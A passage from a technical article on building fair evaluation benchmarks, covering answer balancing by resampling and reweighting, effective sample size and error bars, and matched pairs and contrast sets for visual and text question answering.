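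The pool shrank by 98%, from 192 million questions to 3.9 million. Almost all the questions removed were yes/no questions, which the templates had produced in huge numbers. Questions about whether a statement is true fell from 131 million to 0.59 million, while about 90% of the 2.2 million open questions remained.

In *COVR*, Bogin, Gupta and colleagues (2021) start with an empty test and add questions instead of removing questions from a pool. The questions are about sets of up to five photographs and come from 15 templates, each with the same number of places in the test. They first take every question whose wording also occurs with a different answer. They then add a question with the template's least-used answer so far, preferring the kinds of scene description they have used least. They repeat this greedy step until the places are full.

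Greedy selection fixes the size of the test in advance and makes the answers as even as that size allows. On the COVR test set, always giving the most common answer to each template scored 41.5% after this selection. Most of that is what chance would give, because about three-quarters of the questions are true/false or offer two options, and random guessing would earn about 37 points on those alone. A model that saw only the text scored 44.8%, compared with 67.6% for one that also saw the images, so there seems to have been little skew left for the text-only model to exploit.

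Tran and colleagues ask questions that require outside knowledge about a picture, such as "Who designed this skyscraper?". They group the questions by the property involved, here the architect, and pass only the ten most common answers in each group to the balancing step. Their version of smoothing keeps the answers in the same order of frequency, as in GQA, and runs in many rounds. After 20 rounds it had discarded 26,100 questions, 33.4% of the total. Where possible, it deletes questions about images that have many, to lose as few images as possible. The number of images nevertheless fell by about 35%, from 13,300 to 8,700.

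Tran and colleagues tested 13 models on the questions before and after balancing, with free-form answers. The changes in score ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 3.1, and GPT-4o fell from 62.8 to 60.8. These small changes are weak evidence about whether the balancing worked. The models had not trained on ReasonVQA, so they had not learned its answer frequencies, and all of them could see the images.

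Some builders simply cap how much of a group any one answer can make up. *A Dataset and Benchmark for End-of-Life Desktop Disassembly* (2026) covers questions about taking old computers apart. For one type of question, its builders removed cases until no answer made up more than half of the cases for each computer and kind of component. For another type, they capped each answer at 60% of a group.

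Applied to the 100 apples, the methods give quite different tests:

| Method | Red | Green | Yellow | Questions kept | Score for always answering "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 15 | 5 | 100 | 80% |
| Cap at half the group | 20 | 15 | 5 | 40 | 50% |
| Smoothing, as worked out above | 20 | 10 | 5 | 35 | 57% |
| Greedy selection of 35 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 35 | 43% |
| Full equalisation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 33% |

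With the same number of questions, guessing the usual answer succeeds less often after greedy selection than after smoothing. But greedy selection makes red and green apples equally common, although red ones are much more common in the pool. Smoothing keeps red twice as common as green, which the example requires.

### Choosing the groups

All of these methods remove only the skew between answers in the same group, so clues that the grouping ignores remain. In the original AGQA, "yes" and "no" were equally frequent in every narrow category of questions about whether something happened, yet a model that saw no video answered 72.12% of these questions correctly.

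*AGQA 2.0* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala, 2022) traced the problem to the categories. The question "Were they holding a dish before opening the refrigerator?" had been grouped with every other question about holding a dish. But someone about to open a refrigerator is probably in a kitchen, where people hold dishes. Suppose the group has 60 "yes" and 60 "no" questions, and that half of the 120 mention a refrigerator and half mention a bed. If the answer is "yes" to 50 of the refrigerator questions but only 10 of the bed questions, the group is balanced overall, but a guesser who always answers "yes" to the first kind and "no" to the second scores 83%.

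The revised version adds phrases such as "before opening the refrigerator" to the definition of each group. Questions about the order of events had clues in their indirect descriptions of objects, so the researchers used the questions' programs to define finer groups for them. The blind model's score on the "exists" questions fell from 72.12% to 50.10%. With access to the video, the same model's score fell by about as much, from 72.22% to 50.01%, which shows that its apparent skill on these questions had come entirely from their wording.

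Balancing answers within finer groups discards more questions. In the dish example, equalising the answers separately for refrigerators and beds leaves 40 of the 120 questions. The balanced part of AGQA shrank from 3.9 million questions to 2.27 million, although other corrections to the questions contributed.

If the groups are very small, resampling starts to correct skew that is due only to chance. Equalising two answers in groups of ten would discard about a quarter of the questions even if there were no real skew. Single-question groups can't be balanced, and a builder who deletes every group with only one distinct answer would delete all of them.

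Balancing the data before splitting it is also risky when groups are small. Suppose a group has two "yes" and two "no" questions, and three of them go into the training set. Two of those three then have the opposite answer to the held-out question, so a guesser who picks the group's most common training answer gets it wrong. This makes the test look harder to guess than it is. The effect shrinks as groups grow. Bogin and colleagues avoid it by balancing the training, development and test sets separately.

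There is no grouping that covers everything, and balancing one can unbalance another. Imagine 120 questions about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, half of them set in gardens and half in kitchens. Answers are even for each place but uneven for each animal. The builder deletes half of the "yes" questions about dogs and half of the "no" questions about cats:

| Group | "Yes" and "no" before | "Yes" and "no" after |
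|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 40 and 20 | 20 and 20 |
| Cats | 20 and 40 | 20 and 20 |
| Gardens | 30 and 30 | 15 and 25 |
| Kitchens | 30 and 30 | 25 and 15 |

This happens if, for example, 30 of the 40 dogs that were present were in gardens and 30 of the 40 missing cats were in kitchens. Random deletion then removes mostly "yes" answers from the gardens and mostly "no" answers from the kitchens. The accuracy of guessing from the animal falls from 67% to 50%, but the accuracy of guessing from the place rises from 50% to 62.5%.

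Nested groups cause less trouble, at least for yes/no questions. If "yes" is right for half of the questions in every narrow group, it is also right for half of the questions in any broad group made up of them. With open questions, balancing the narrow groups doesn't guarantee that the broad group is balanced. For example, equalising red, green and yellow for apples, and green and yellow for bananas, makes red the least common colour overall. GQA and AGQA can have this problem because both smooth the broad groups before the narrow ones, and the later deletions can change the answer distribution in the broad groups.

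When groups cross, as animals and places do, the builder can balance every combination separately, which makes the groups smaller, or look for a compromise. *FitAQA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test about exercise videos, uses mixed-integer linear programming, a method for finding the best selection under many constraints at once. The program makes the answers more even while preserving the range of videos, questions and answer options. Some skew remains in the perception questions, where always choosing the option that describes correct form scores 41.1% and random guessing scores 33.6%. This skew matters because models such as Gemma-4-31B (43.4%) and Qwen3-VL-8B (41.3%) barely beat that fixed choice or only equal it.

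Balancing can sensibly start with the feature that determines the answer. *FactoryBench* (2026), which asks about sensor data from industrial robots, has a 3,000-question version balanced across its 21 templates and, within each template, on that feature. Testing a blind model can then show whether the groups are still too coarse, as it did for AGQA.

### Smoothing or full equalisation

Hudson and Manning favor smoothing because they think the answers should keep some real-world tendencies. If a photograph is too blurred to show whether an apple is red or green, "red" is the better guess, and they regard such educated guessing as legitimate for both people and machines. For this reason, they think tests that deliberately use different answer frequencies from the training set may penalize models unfairly.

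This reason is weaker than it looks because, after smoothing, 57% of the example's apples are red, which matches neither the pool nor apples in general. A score on the smoothed set therefore does not estimate a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs, and it still includes some credit for guessing. Researchers can measure accuracy on ordinary photographs with the original pool.

The practical reasons for smoothing are better. It keeps more questions, 35 instead of 15 in the example, so it loses less statistical precision. It also limits the harm from wrong labels, which do the most damage among rare answers. If two of the five "yellow" apples are mislabelled red ones, errors make up 2% of the original pool, 6% of the smoothed set and 13% of the equalised one. Mistakes of this kind are common in generated tests. The people who checked a sample of AGQA for Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues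 agreed with only 86% of its answers.

The drawback of smoothing is that guessing the usual answer still helps a model's score. By the formula A = k + (1 − k)B, a model that works out half of the answers beats a pure guesser by 10 points on the original apple questions, by 21 on the smoothed set and by 33 on the equalised one. Smoothing also preserves the order of the answers, so the best guess stays the same. A model that learned from any ordinary source that apples are usually red can still score higher by always answering "red" than by always giving any other answer.

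Equalising the answers to yes/no questions usually leaves enough questions to use, especially if a program wrote them, because both answers tend to be common. Open questions often have many rare answers, and equalising those would leave almost no questions. AGQA therefore equalises the answers to yes/no questions and smooths the answer distribution for open questions.

The AGQA 2.0 results fit this division. No blind model scored above 51% on questions with two possible answers. On open questions, the best blind model scored 31.6%, while always giving the most common answer scored only 13.1%. The difference may come from skew that the 30% limit allows inside narrow groups, or from wording that wasn't used to form the groups, but we can't tell which from these scores.

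## Reweighting, and what balance costs in sample size and coverage

Resampling discards sound questions because their answers are too common. Reweighting keeps every question and changes how much each one counts. If an answer a has share p(a) in its group and should have share q(a), every question with that answer gets the weight

w(a) = q(a) / p(a)

Reweighting gives each question a weight equal to its answer's target share of the test set divided by that answer's actual share. The score is the total weight of the questions the model answers correctly, divided by the total weight of all the questions. Resampling uses the same ratio of target to actual share to set the chance of keeping each question. With equal target shares for the 100 apple questions (80 red, 15 green, 5 yellow), one question about a yellow apple counts as much as 16 about red ones.

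### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy is the weighted score with equal target shares. It needs no explicit weights because it equals the plain average of the model's accuracy on each answer. The *balanced_accuracy_score* function in the Python library scikit-learn computes it this way, and according to its documentation, the weighted calculation gives the same result.

Suppose a model is right about 76 of the 80 red apples, 9 of the 15 green ones and 1 of the 5 yellow ones. Its ordinary accuracy is 86%. Its accuracies on the three colours are 95%, 60% and 20%, which average to a balanced accuracy of 58%. A model that always answers "red" has a balanced accuracy of 33%.

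A builder who instead keeps five random questions of each colour should also expect this model to score 58%, since its accuracy on a random sample of green-apple questions is, on average, the same as its accuracy on all of them. The score on any single draw of 15 questions may be higher or lower by chance. Balanced accuracy is the average score over all possible draws, so the builder doesn't have to pick one.

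Kafle and Kanan (2017), in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, give a case where ordinary and balanced accuracy differ greatly. They tested MCB-A, a model that had won a visual question answering contest, on whether various objects were present in photographs. It was right 86.3% of the time when the answer was "yes" and 11.2% when it was "no". Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, was therefore 48.8%, slightly below the 50% for always answering "yes". In the original VQA data, 79% of the questions beginning "Is there a" have the answer "yes". On a test with that mix, the same two accuracies would give MCB-A an ordinary accuracy of 70.5%.

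Weights must be calculated within each group to remove skew inside groups. The metaphor test described earlier is nearly even overall, so weights based on the overall totals would all be close to 1, and the lookup table of majority labels would still score about 69%. Weighting the labels separately for each verb lowers the table's score to 50% on every verb that has both labels. The single literal use of "face" then counts as much as its nine metaphorical uses together.

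### Weighting question types as well as answers

Kafle and Kanan used weights at two levels in TDIUC, a visual test with 1.65 million questions of 12 types. It has 657,134 questions about whether an object is present but only 521 about what an object can be used for. The per-type score is the average of the 12 accuracies, so every type counts equally. The normalised score is the average of the balanced accuracies within each type. They also report harmonic means, which are low if a model does badly on any one type.

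| Score on TDIUC | Usual answer for the type | Model without the image | MCB-A | RAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 51.2 | 62.7 | 81.9 | 84.3 |
| Per-type average | 31.1 | 39.3 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| Normalised average | 15.6 | 21.5 | 42.2 | 41.0 |
| Normalised harmonic mean | 0.8 | 8.4 | 27.3 | 24.0 |

Both image models (MCB-A and RAU) lose about half their score when every answer counts equally. On scene recognition, where five answers cover over 80% of the questions, MCB-A falls from 93.1% to 38.5%. Kafle and Kanan read such drops as a sign that the models rely on answer frequencies. Rare answers might also be harder, so they trained a simpler version of the model only on questions with rare answers. On such questions, this rare-answer version scored 50.1%, and the version trained on all questions scored 38.6%. This supports their reading, although the rare-answer version also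 had fewer answers to choose from.

Weighting every question type equally makes a few questions very influential. A question about an object's use counts over a thousand times as much as one about an object's presence. The printed percentages imply that the test portion had only 171 use questions. MCB-A leads RAU by 0.09 points on the per-type average, but RAU would have led if it had answered two more of those 171 questions correctly.

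### Weights without fixed groups

Weights can also correct for a shortcut that doesn't divide the questions into neat groups. In *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) studied pairs of questions from the website Quora, where the task is to decide whether the two questions mean the same thing. They trained a random forest on three counts: how often each of the two questions occurs in the dataset, and how many other questions are paired with both. The forest was right on 79.63% of the test pairs without using the text of the questions, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer.

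Their remedy is to estimate what a model would score if these counts revealed nothing about the answer. They call this leakage-neutral evaluation:

1. For each pair with counts l, estimate r, the probability that a pair with such counts is a duplicate. The estimate comes from forests that did not train on the pair itself.
2. Choose π, the share of duplicates in the imagined neutral collection.
3. Calculate s, the probability that the collectors were looking for a duplicate when they drew a pair with these counts: s = (1 − π)r / [(1 − π)r + π(1 − r)].
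4. Give the pair a weight of 1/s if it is a duplicate and 1/(1 − s) if it isn't.

If π is one half, s equals r, and the method amounts to balanced accuracy among pairs with similar counts. If 90% of those pairs are duplicates, each non-duplicate gets nine times the weight of a duplicate.

The weights lowered the forest's score to 54.40%, close to the 51.62% that a constant answer now earned. They also reversed the ranking of two neural networks. The network trained without weights fell from 83.97% to 78.76%, while the one trained with them fell from 82.90% to 80.11%. The second network also did better on two other datasets, so the weighted score was probably the better guide. However, one of those results is weak support, because both networks scored below the 66% or so that a constant answer gets on MSRP, a paraphrase dataset. The first scored 51.9% and the second 56.8%.

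The method assumes that in the neutral collection the counts would be unrelated to the answer, and that the collectors' choices depended only on the counts. Zhang and colleagues say they do not know how far these assumptions hold for Quora. The weights averaged 1 but ranged from 0.51 to 4,953, because a pair whose label is very unusual for its counts gets a very large weight. For such a pair, a small error in r can change the weight a great deal, which Zhang and colleagues say is why the forest kept some of its advantage.

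### The effective size of a weighted test

A score that depends mostly on a few heavy questions is imprecise. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted questions that would give the same precision. The survey statistician Leslie Kish approximated it as

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where both sums run over all questions. If one of 10,000 pairs had a weight of 4,953 and the others averaged 1, the effective sample size would be less than ten. That pair was probably not in the Quora test set, since it would have moved the constant answer's score much further from 50%. But Zhang and colleagues' averages over ten training runs do not remove the error due to the choice of test pairs, so their network's 1.35-point lead is hard to judge without knowing n_eff.

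For a group with two answers, the cost of balance follows directly from the skew. Let the group have n questions and the common answer a share p:

- Discarding cuts the common answer to the count of the rare one and keeps 2(1 − p)n questions.
- Reweighting gives each common-answer question the weight 1/(2p) and each rare-answer question 1/(2(1 − p)). The weights add up to n and their squares to n/(4p(1 − p)), so n_eff = 4p(1 − p)n.

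With 100 questions and p = 0.9, discarding leaves 20 questions, while reweighting gives an effective sample size of 36. The second number is 2p times the first, so by this formula reweighting never gives more than twice the effective sample size of discarding.

The same approach works for more answers, with an effective sample size of n_eff = n / Σ(q²/p). Weighting the apple questions so that each colour counts equally gives an effective sample size of 32, compared with the 15 questions left by discarding. Weighting them to the smoothed shares from the last section gives 73, compared with 35 left by discarding. Adding one question about a brown apple would cut the effective sample size under equal weighting from 32 to about 12, because that question would determine a quarter of the score.

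### From sample size to detectable gaps

The standard error of a score is roughly how far the score typically lies from the value that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give. For a model with accuracy a on n questions, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n), with the effective sample size n_eff in place of n if the questions have unequal weights. At 80% accuracy, this is 4.0 percentage points for 100 questions, 6.7 for 36 and 8.9 for 20.

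Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to turn standard errors into the smallest gap between two models that a test can reliably detect:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE(A − B)

The first number limits false alarms to 5% when the models are equally good, and the second gives an 80% chance of noticing a real gap of size δ. SE(A − B) is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. If the models answered separate sets of questions, it would be about 1.4 times the standard error of one score. If they answer the same questions, a hard question usually lowers both scores and partly cancels out:

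Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Miller therefore recommends comparing the models question by question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this difference for more than a hundred thousand pairs of language models and found that, on most tests, SE(A − B) is about as large as the standard error of a single model's score. That rule comes from unweighted tests. If it also holds after balancing, the two-answer group gives these values at 80% accuracy:

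| | Effective questions | Standard error | Smallest detectable gap | The same gap with 50 such groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 100 | 4.0 | 11.2 | 1.6 |
| Reweighted | 36 | 6.7 | 18.7 | 2.6 |
| Discarded to equal counts | 20 | 8.9 | 25.1 | 3.5 |

In Miller's example, detecting a three-point gap takes 969 independent questions. If the usual answer is correct for 90% of the questions in every group, a test builder would need about 2,700 questions to reach that effective size by reweighting, or about 4,850 by discarding surplus questions.

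Kish's formula is exact here only if the model is equally accurate on common and rare answers. The variance of balanced accuracy for two answers is

Var = ¼ × [a₁(1 − a₁)/(pn) + a₂(1 − a₂)/((1 − p)n)]

where a₁ is the accuracy on the common answer and a₂ on the rare one. A model with 95% on the common answer and 50% on the rare one has a standard error of 8.0 points after reweighting, while Kish's formula gives 7.4. After discarding it is 8.6, so most of reweighting's apparent advantage has gone. A model that gives the common answer whenever it is unsure may get every common-answer question right. All its mistakes are then among the ten rare-answer questions, which both methods keep, and the two standard errors are the same.

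With so few rare answers, the usual error bars can also be too narrow. If a model gets all ten right, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, an alternative designed for proportions, runs from 72% to 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of various sizes and found that even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model, and Bayesian ones for comparing models on small tests. Their main simulations favoured the Bayesian method by drawing the true accuracies from the distribution it assumes, but it usually did at least as well as the standard method when they changed that distribution.

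Running the models repeatedly can recover some of the lost precision. Language models often give different answers to the same question, and averaging over several attempts reduces this noise. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that averaging lowers the gap needed for statistical significance from 8 points to between 2 and 4. But repeating the same ten rare-answer questions doesn't make them more representative of the others the builder could have asked.

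Ranking many models requires larger gaps still. Six models form 15 pairs, and if each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm is quite likely. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 15, which makes the smallest detectable gap about a third larger. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's methods to any number of models, including on tests with unequal numbers of questions per topic. Using six models and 1,497 exam questions, the paper concludes that an analysis must account for both the pairing and the number of comparisons.

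### Questions that share an image or a text

These calculations treat the questions as independent. Questions about the same photograph form a cluster and are not independent, because a model that misreads the photograph may get several of them wrong. Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for each pair of questions in the same cluster. The term is positive when a model tends to get both right or both wrong. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for clusters raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was 10%.

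If n questions come in clusters of m, and results within a cluster have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). For example, 5,000 questions, ten for each of 500 images, have an effective sample size of 1,786 if the correlation is 0.2. A builder who has to remove 4,000 of them can keep two questions per image, for an effective sample size of 833, or keep all ten for just 100 images, for an effective sample size of 357. Tran and colleagues deleted questions mainly from images that had many, which also protected the precision of their test.

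Clustering affects comparisons between models too. Miller gives a version of the formula for paired differences, in which a cluster matters only if one model does unusually well or badly on it relative to the other. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also understated uncertainty on small tests.

### Groups that no weight can balance

If all the questions in a group have the same answer, reweighting cannot help, because there is no question with the missing answer to give weight to. Averaging over the answers that occur gives the ordinary accuracy, so a guesser still scores 100% on that group. Leakage-neutral weights have the same limit, because Zhang and colleagues' proof requires both labels to be possible for every combination of counts.

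TDIUC has such a group. Its "absurd" questions ask about things that are not in the photograph, and the correct answer is always "Does not apply". A guesser that always gives the usual answer for each question type scores 100% on this group even after normalisation, which accounts for 8.3 of its 15.6 points. Merging groups is a better solution here because the absurd questions are copies of questions that make sense for other photographs. A builder could group them by wording and balance "Does not apply" against the real answers. This matters because the model without the image got 96.7% of the absurd questions right, but only 6.8% of the same questions when they did apply.

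If a group can't be merged, the builder has to drop it or find new questions for it. Dropping every single-answer group can remove many questions from a test with small groups. If an answer is correct 10% of the time, about a third of ten-question groups will not contain it, just by chance.

Groups with very few examples of the rarer answer cause nearly as much trouble. Suppose a test has 100 questions beginning "Is there a clock", 98 of them answered "yes", and 100 questions of another kind with evenly split answers. Balancing the clock questions by weight, while letting them make up half the score, gives the whole test an effective size of 29, whereas the other group alone has an effective size of 100. Discarding surplus "yes" questions instead leaves four clock questions, so the test has 104 questions but hardly covers clocks. The builder has to choose between a precise score and one that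 represents both kinds of question.

Removal can also change the mix of skills when no group disappears entirely. VSI-Bench-Debiased keeps 2,362 of the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench, after Brown and colleagues removed those that were easiest to guess from answer statistics. The test has three levels of questions about the direction of one object from another:

| Relative-direction questions | Before | Removed | After |
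|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 217 | 2.3% | 212 |
| Medium | 378 | 85.7% | 54 |
| Hard | 373 | 68.9% | 116 |

Easy questions went from 22% of the direction questions to 55%. A model that gets 60% of the easy questions right, 45% of the medium ones and 35% of the hard ones would score 50.3% on direction instead of 44.5%, with no change in its accuracy at each level. Its score on the medium questions would also be less certain, with a standard error of 6.8 points instead of 2.6. Because of this changed mix, Brown and colleagues released the set as a separate test, not as a replacement for VSI-Bench.

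Weighting the ten question types to restore their original shares in VSI-Bench would lower the effective sample size only modestly, from 2,362 to about 2,010. Each remaining medium direction question would count about three times as much as an average question. But the 54 medium direction questions that remain may differ from the 324 that were removed, and reweighting cannot correct for that.

Uneven coverage affects other tests as well. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) sorted the questions of 19 multiple-choice tests into clusters and measured how evenly models performed across them. When they removed questions that were too similar to each other, accuracy stayed about the same on tests where performance was even but changed significantly on the uneven ones. The clusters are based on similarities in the models' predictions, so they may not correspond to separate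 skills.

### Discarding, weighting or collecting

Suppose a builder has 100 questions, 90 with the common answer and 10 with the rare one, and wants guessing to score 50%. The table compares five options for a model with a balanced accuracy of 80%. The last column applies if the model gets every common-answer question and 60% of the rare-answer questions right.

| Option | Common and rare answers | Effective questions | Standard error, equal accuracy on both answers | Smallest detectable gap, equal accuracy | Standard error, all mistakes on rare answers |
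|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard 80 common | 10 and 10 | 20 | 8.9 | 25 | 7.7 |
| Reweight | 90 and 10 | 36 | 6.7 | 19 | 7.7 |
| Collect 80 at random, then reweight | 162 and 18 | 65 | 5.0 | 14 | 5.8 |
| Collect 25 rare, then reweight | 90 and 35 | 101 | 4.0 | 11 | 4.1 |
| Collect 80 rare | 90 and 90 | 180 | 3.0 | 8 | 2.6 |

Reweighting needs no preparation and is never less precise than discarding questions. But it requires running every model on 100 questions instead of 20, and anyone who forgets the weights will report the inflated score. Discarding makes more sense when questions are plentiful or models are expensive to run. GQA still had 1.7 million questions after its reduction, so lost precision was hardly a concern.

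Neither method adds any rare-answer questions. Adding 25 restores the effective size of the original test and helps more than adding 80 questions collected at random. Finding that many at random would take about 250 new questions, so the builder has to search for them deliberately.

Deliberately searching for more questions can introduce a new shortcut if the added questions differ from the old ones in some other way. Quora's first sample had too many duplicates, so the company added non-duplicates, some from pairs of "related questions". Zhang and colleagues suspect that these additions are why the number of times a question occurs in the dataset is so informative about whether a pair is a duplicate, since the added questions may have occurred only a few times.

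## Adding matched questions with different answers

A builder who needs more questions with rare answers can reuse existing questions. The builder keeps a question, such as "What color is the apple?", and finds or makes a case that is as close as possible to the original but has a different answer. The original and new cases are scored together as a *matched pair*. *Pair accuracy* is the share of pairs in which a model answers correctly for both cases.

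A guesser that sees only the question gives the same answer to both members of a pair, so it never gets both right and its pair accuracy is zero, no matter how well it has learned the answer frequencies. It can still get up to 50% of the individual questions right.

Random guessing does better on pairs than a fixed guess. With two possible answers, a coin-flipper gets half of the single questions right and a quarter of the pairs. With k options the figures are 1/k and 1/k², so four options give 25% and 6.25%. A pair accuracy of 25% on yes/no questions may therefore mean nothing, or it may come from a model that sees some differences but mostly sticks to its favourite answer. The share of pairs with both answers wrong separates the two cases. If a is the accuracy on single questions, P the pair accuracy and W the share of pairs with both answers wrong, then

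P = 2a − 1 + W

A coin-flipper gets both questions in a pair right 25% of the time and both wrong 25% of the time. A model that gets both right 25% of the time but both wrong only 2% of the time has a single-question accuracy of 61.5%, which it can't have reached from the question alone.

### Editing clip-art scenes

In *Yin and Yang*, Zhang and colleagues paired clip-art scenes that give opposite answers to the same yes/no question. They used clip art because it is far easier to edit than photographs. Workers received a scene and a question and had to change the scene just enough to reverse the answer. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", they could move the sun into open sky. They were told to try changing expressions and poses first, then moving objects, and only then adding or removing them. The question also had to make sense for the new scene. For a question about whether a woman was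 sitting on a couch, a worker could make her stand up but could not delete her.

The researchers then trained models with and without access to the scenes, on both the original and the balanced data:

| Model and training data | Original test | Balanced test | Both scenes of a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, original data | 78.9 | 66.0 | 0 |
| With the scene, original data | 79.2 | 68.1 | 9.8 |
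| Blind, balanced data | 60.8 | 63.3 | 0 |
| With the scene, balanced data | 72.8 | 74.7 | 34.7 |

Seeing the scene raised the score by 0.3 points on the original test and by 11 points when both the training and test data were balanced. The blind models still score above 60% on the balanced test, mainly because the VQA scoring rule gives partial credit when annotators disagree. About a fifth of the questions in the balanced test also had no usable partner, and the pair test leaves those questions out.

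A second model, which used a general description of the whole scene, got 23.1% of the pairs right after balanced training, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. But it beat the blind model by almost eight points on the balanced test, so it was clearly using the scene.

Workers could not reverse the answer for 2,137 of the 17,760 scenes they received. The clip-art library had no rain and no open doors, so the answer to "Is it raining?" was always "no". Editing therefore failed on some of the questions that are easiest to guess. Some finished edits also failed, since the majority answer from ten people did not match the editor's intended answer for about 15% of the balanced test.

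### Finding partners for photographs

For VQA v2, the second version of the VQA dataset, Goyal and colleagues had workers search for a second photograph instead of editing the first. For each question, a worker saw the original answer and the 24 photographs that an image-recognition network rated most similar to the first photograph. The worker picked one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photograph. The dataset grew from 614,000 questions to about 1.1 million.

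Goyal and colleagues compared a blind model with MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA contest:

| Training data and test data | Blind model | MCB | MCB's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and old | 48.2 | 60.4 | 12.2 |
| Old and new | 41.4 | 54.2 | 12.8 |
| New (same size as old) and new | 41.5 | 56.1 | 14.6 |
| New (all) and new | 43.0 | 59.1 | 16.1 |

Models trained on the old data lost six or seven points on the new test. The blind model's loss must come from the changed answers, since it never sees a picture. MCB may also have found the new photographs harder because they were so similar to the old ones. But its score fell by 10.8 points on yes/no questions and by only about three on the others, which suggests that much of the drop came from guesses that no longer work. MCB's lead over the blind model hardly changed when only the test was new, but it grew when the models also trained on pairs.

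Goyal and colleagues scored another image model on pairs. Training it on the new data instead of the old raised the share of pairs it answered correctly from 13.5% to 17.7%, and lowered the share in which it gave the same answer to both photographs from 59.9% to 49.4%.

Hudson and Manning object that 29% of the questions have no partner, that answers to open questions are still largely unbalanced, and that blind models still answer 67% of yes/no questions and 27% of open ones correctly. The 29% is consistent with Goyal and colleagues' own figures. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of questions, often because the object was too small or the answer too unusual, as with a banana that isn't yellow. In about 9% of the remaining cases, the correct answer for the new photograph turned out to be the same as for the old one.

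The blind model scored 67% on yes/no questions, but always answering "yes" scored 61% under the same partial-credit rule, so the model gained only six points from reading the question. On open questions, however, a constant answer scored about 1% and the blind model scored 27%, close to the 30% that a blind model had scored on the original VQA.

There is a limit to how much pairing can reduce skew in open questions. If each of the 100 apple questions, 80 of which have the answer "red", gets a partner with a different answer, between 80 and 100 of the resulting 200 questions have the answer "red". The exact number depends on how many of the green and yellow apples get red partners. Always answering "red" then scores 40–50%, compared with 33% after full equalisation. This strategy would score zero on pair accuracy, but the standard VQA v2 score counts every question separately.

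### Contrast sets

Text is easier to edit than photographs, and an editor can make several variants of one example. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, propose that the builders of a dataset write these variants themselves, because they know best what it should test. A *contrast set* is a group of examples made from one original by small edits that usually change the correct answer. For instance, replacing "once" with "before" in a sentence about an astronaut's career reverses the order of two events.

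They call a model consistent on a set C(x), made from the original x, if its answer ŷ equals the correct answer y′ for every example (x′, y′) in the set. In their results, the model must also get the original right. They made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. Accuracy on the edited examples was between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower than on the original test. Four of the ten show how the results varied:

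| Dataset and task | Original test | Edited examples | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM: does an opinion support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English: which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last column falls partly because getting several examples right is harder than getting one right. On IMDb, where each set has one edit, the model would get 0.938 × 0.842, or 79%, of sets right if its errors were unrelated, which is about what it scored. On UD English, unrelated errors would give about 30%, but the parser (a program that works out sentence structure) scored only 17.3%. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", the phrase beginning with "with" describes the demanding. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders",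 it describes the talks. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser strongly preferred one attachment and almost never changed it to suit the rest of the phrase.

Edited examples might be harder or contain more errors, so the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, excluding whoever had written the examples. Their score fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, where the model's fell by 9.6. On Quoref, a reading test, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so extra difficulty or faulty edits may explain a good part of the model's drop on that dataset.

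For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, so a thousand would take 17–50 hours. Edits for the parser took 15 minutes each because someone had to annotate the new sentence structure. Gardner and colleagues advise against choosing edits by whether a particular model fails on them, because the test would then reflect that model's quirks. They also note that contrast sets, like partial-input baselines, can reveal a fault but can't rule one out.

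### Counterfactual edits and the traces they leave

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, gave similar work to crowd workers. Some had to turn negative film reviews into positive ones, or the reverse, without unnecessary changes. Others rewrote the premise or the hypothesis in sentence pairs from SNLI, the natural language inference dataset, to fit a different label. Revising a review took about five minutes, and revising a sentence took about four. The study cost $10,778, or roughly 94 cents for each revised text in the final data. Other workers then checked the new inference labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the inference data.

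A simple word-based classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews scored 80% on original reviews and 51% on revised ones. BERT, which was pretrained on a large amount of other text, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. The word-based classifier had learned to associate "romantic" with praise and "horror" with criticism. Editors had no reason to change a film's genre, so these words stayed in the review when the label changed.

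The results for a hypothesis-only model show how much depends on which part the editor changes. Trained on the full SNLI data, this model scored 69.0% on original examples. On the revised examples together it scored 34.3%, almost exactly what always giving the most common label would earn. But that average combines two very different results:

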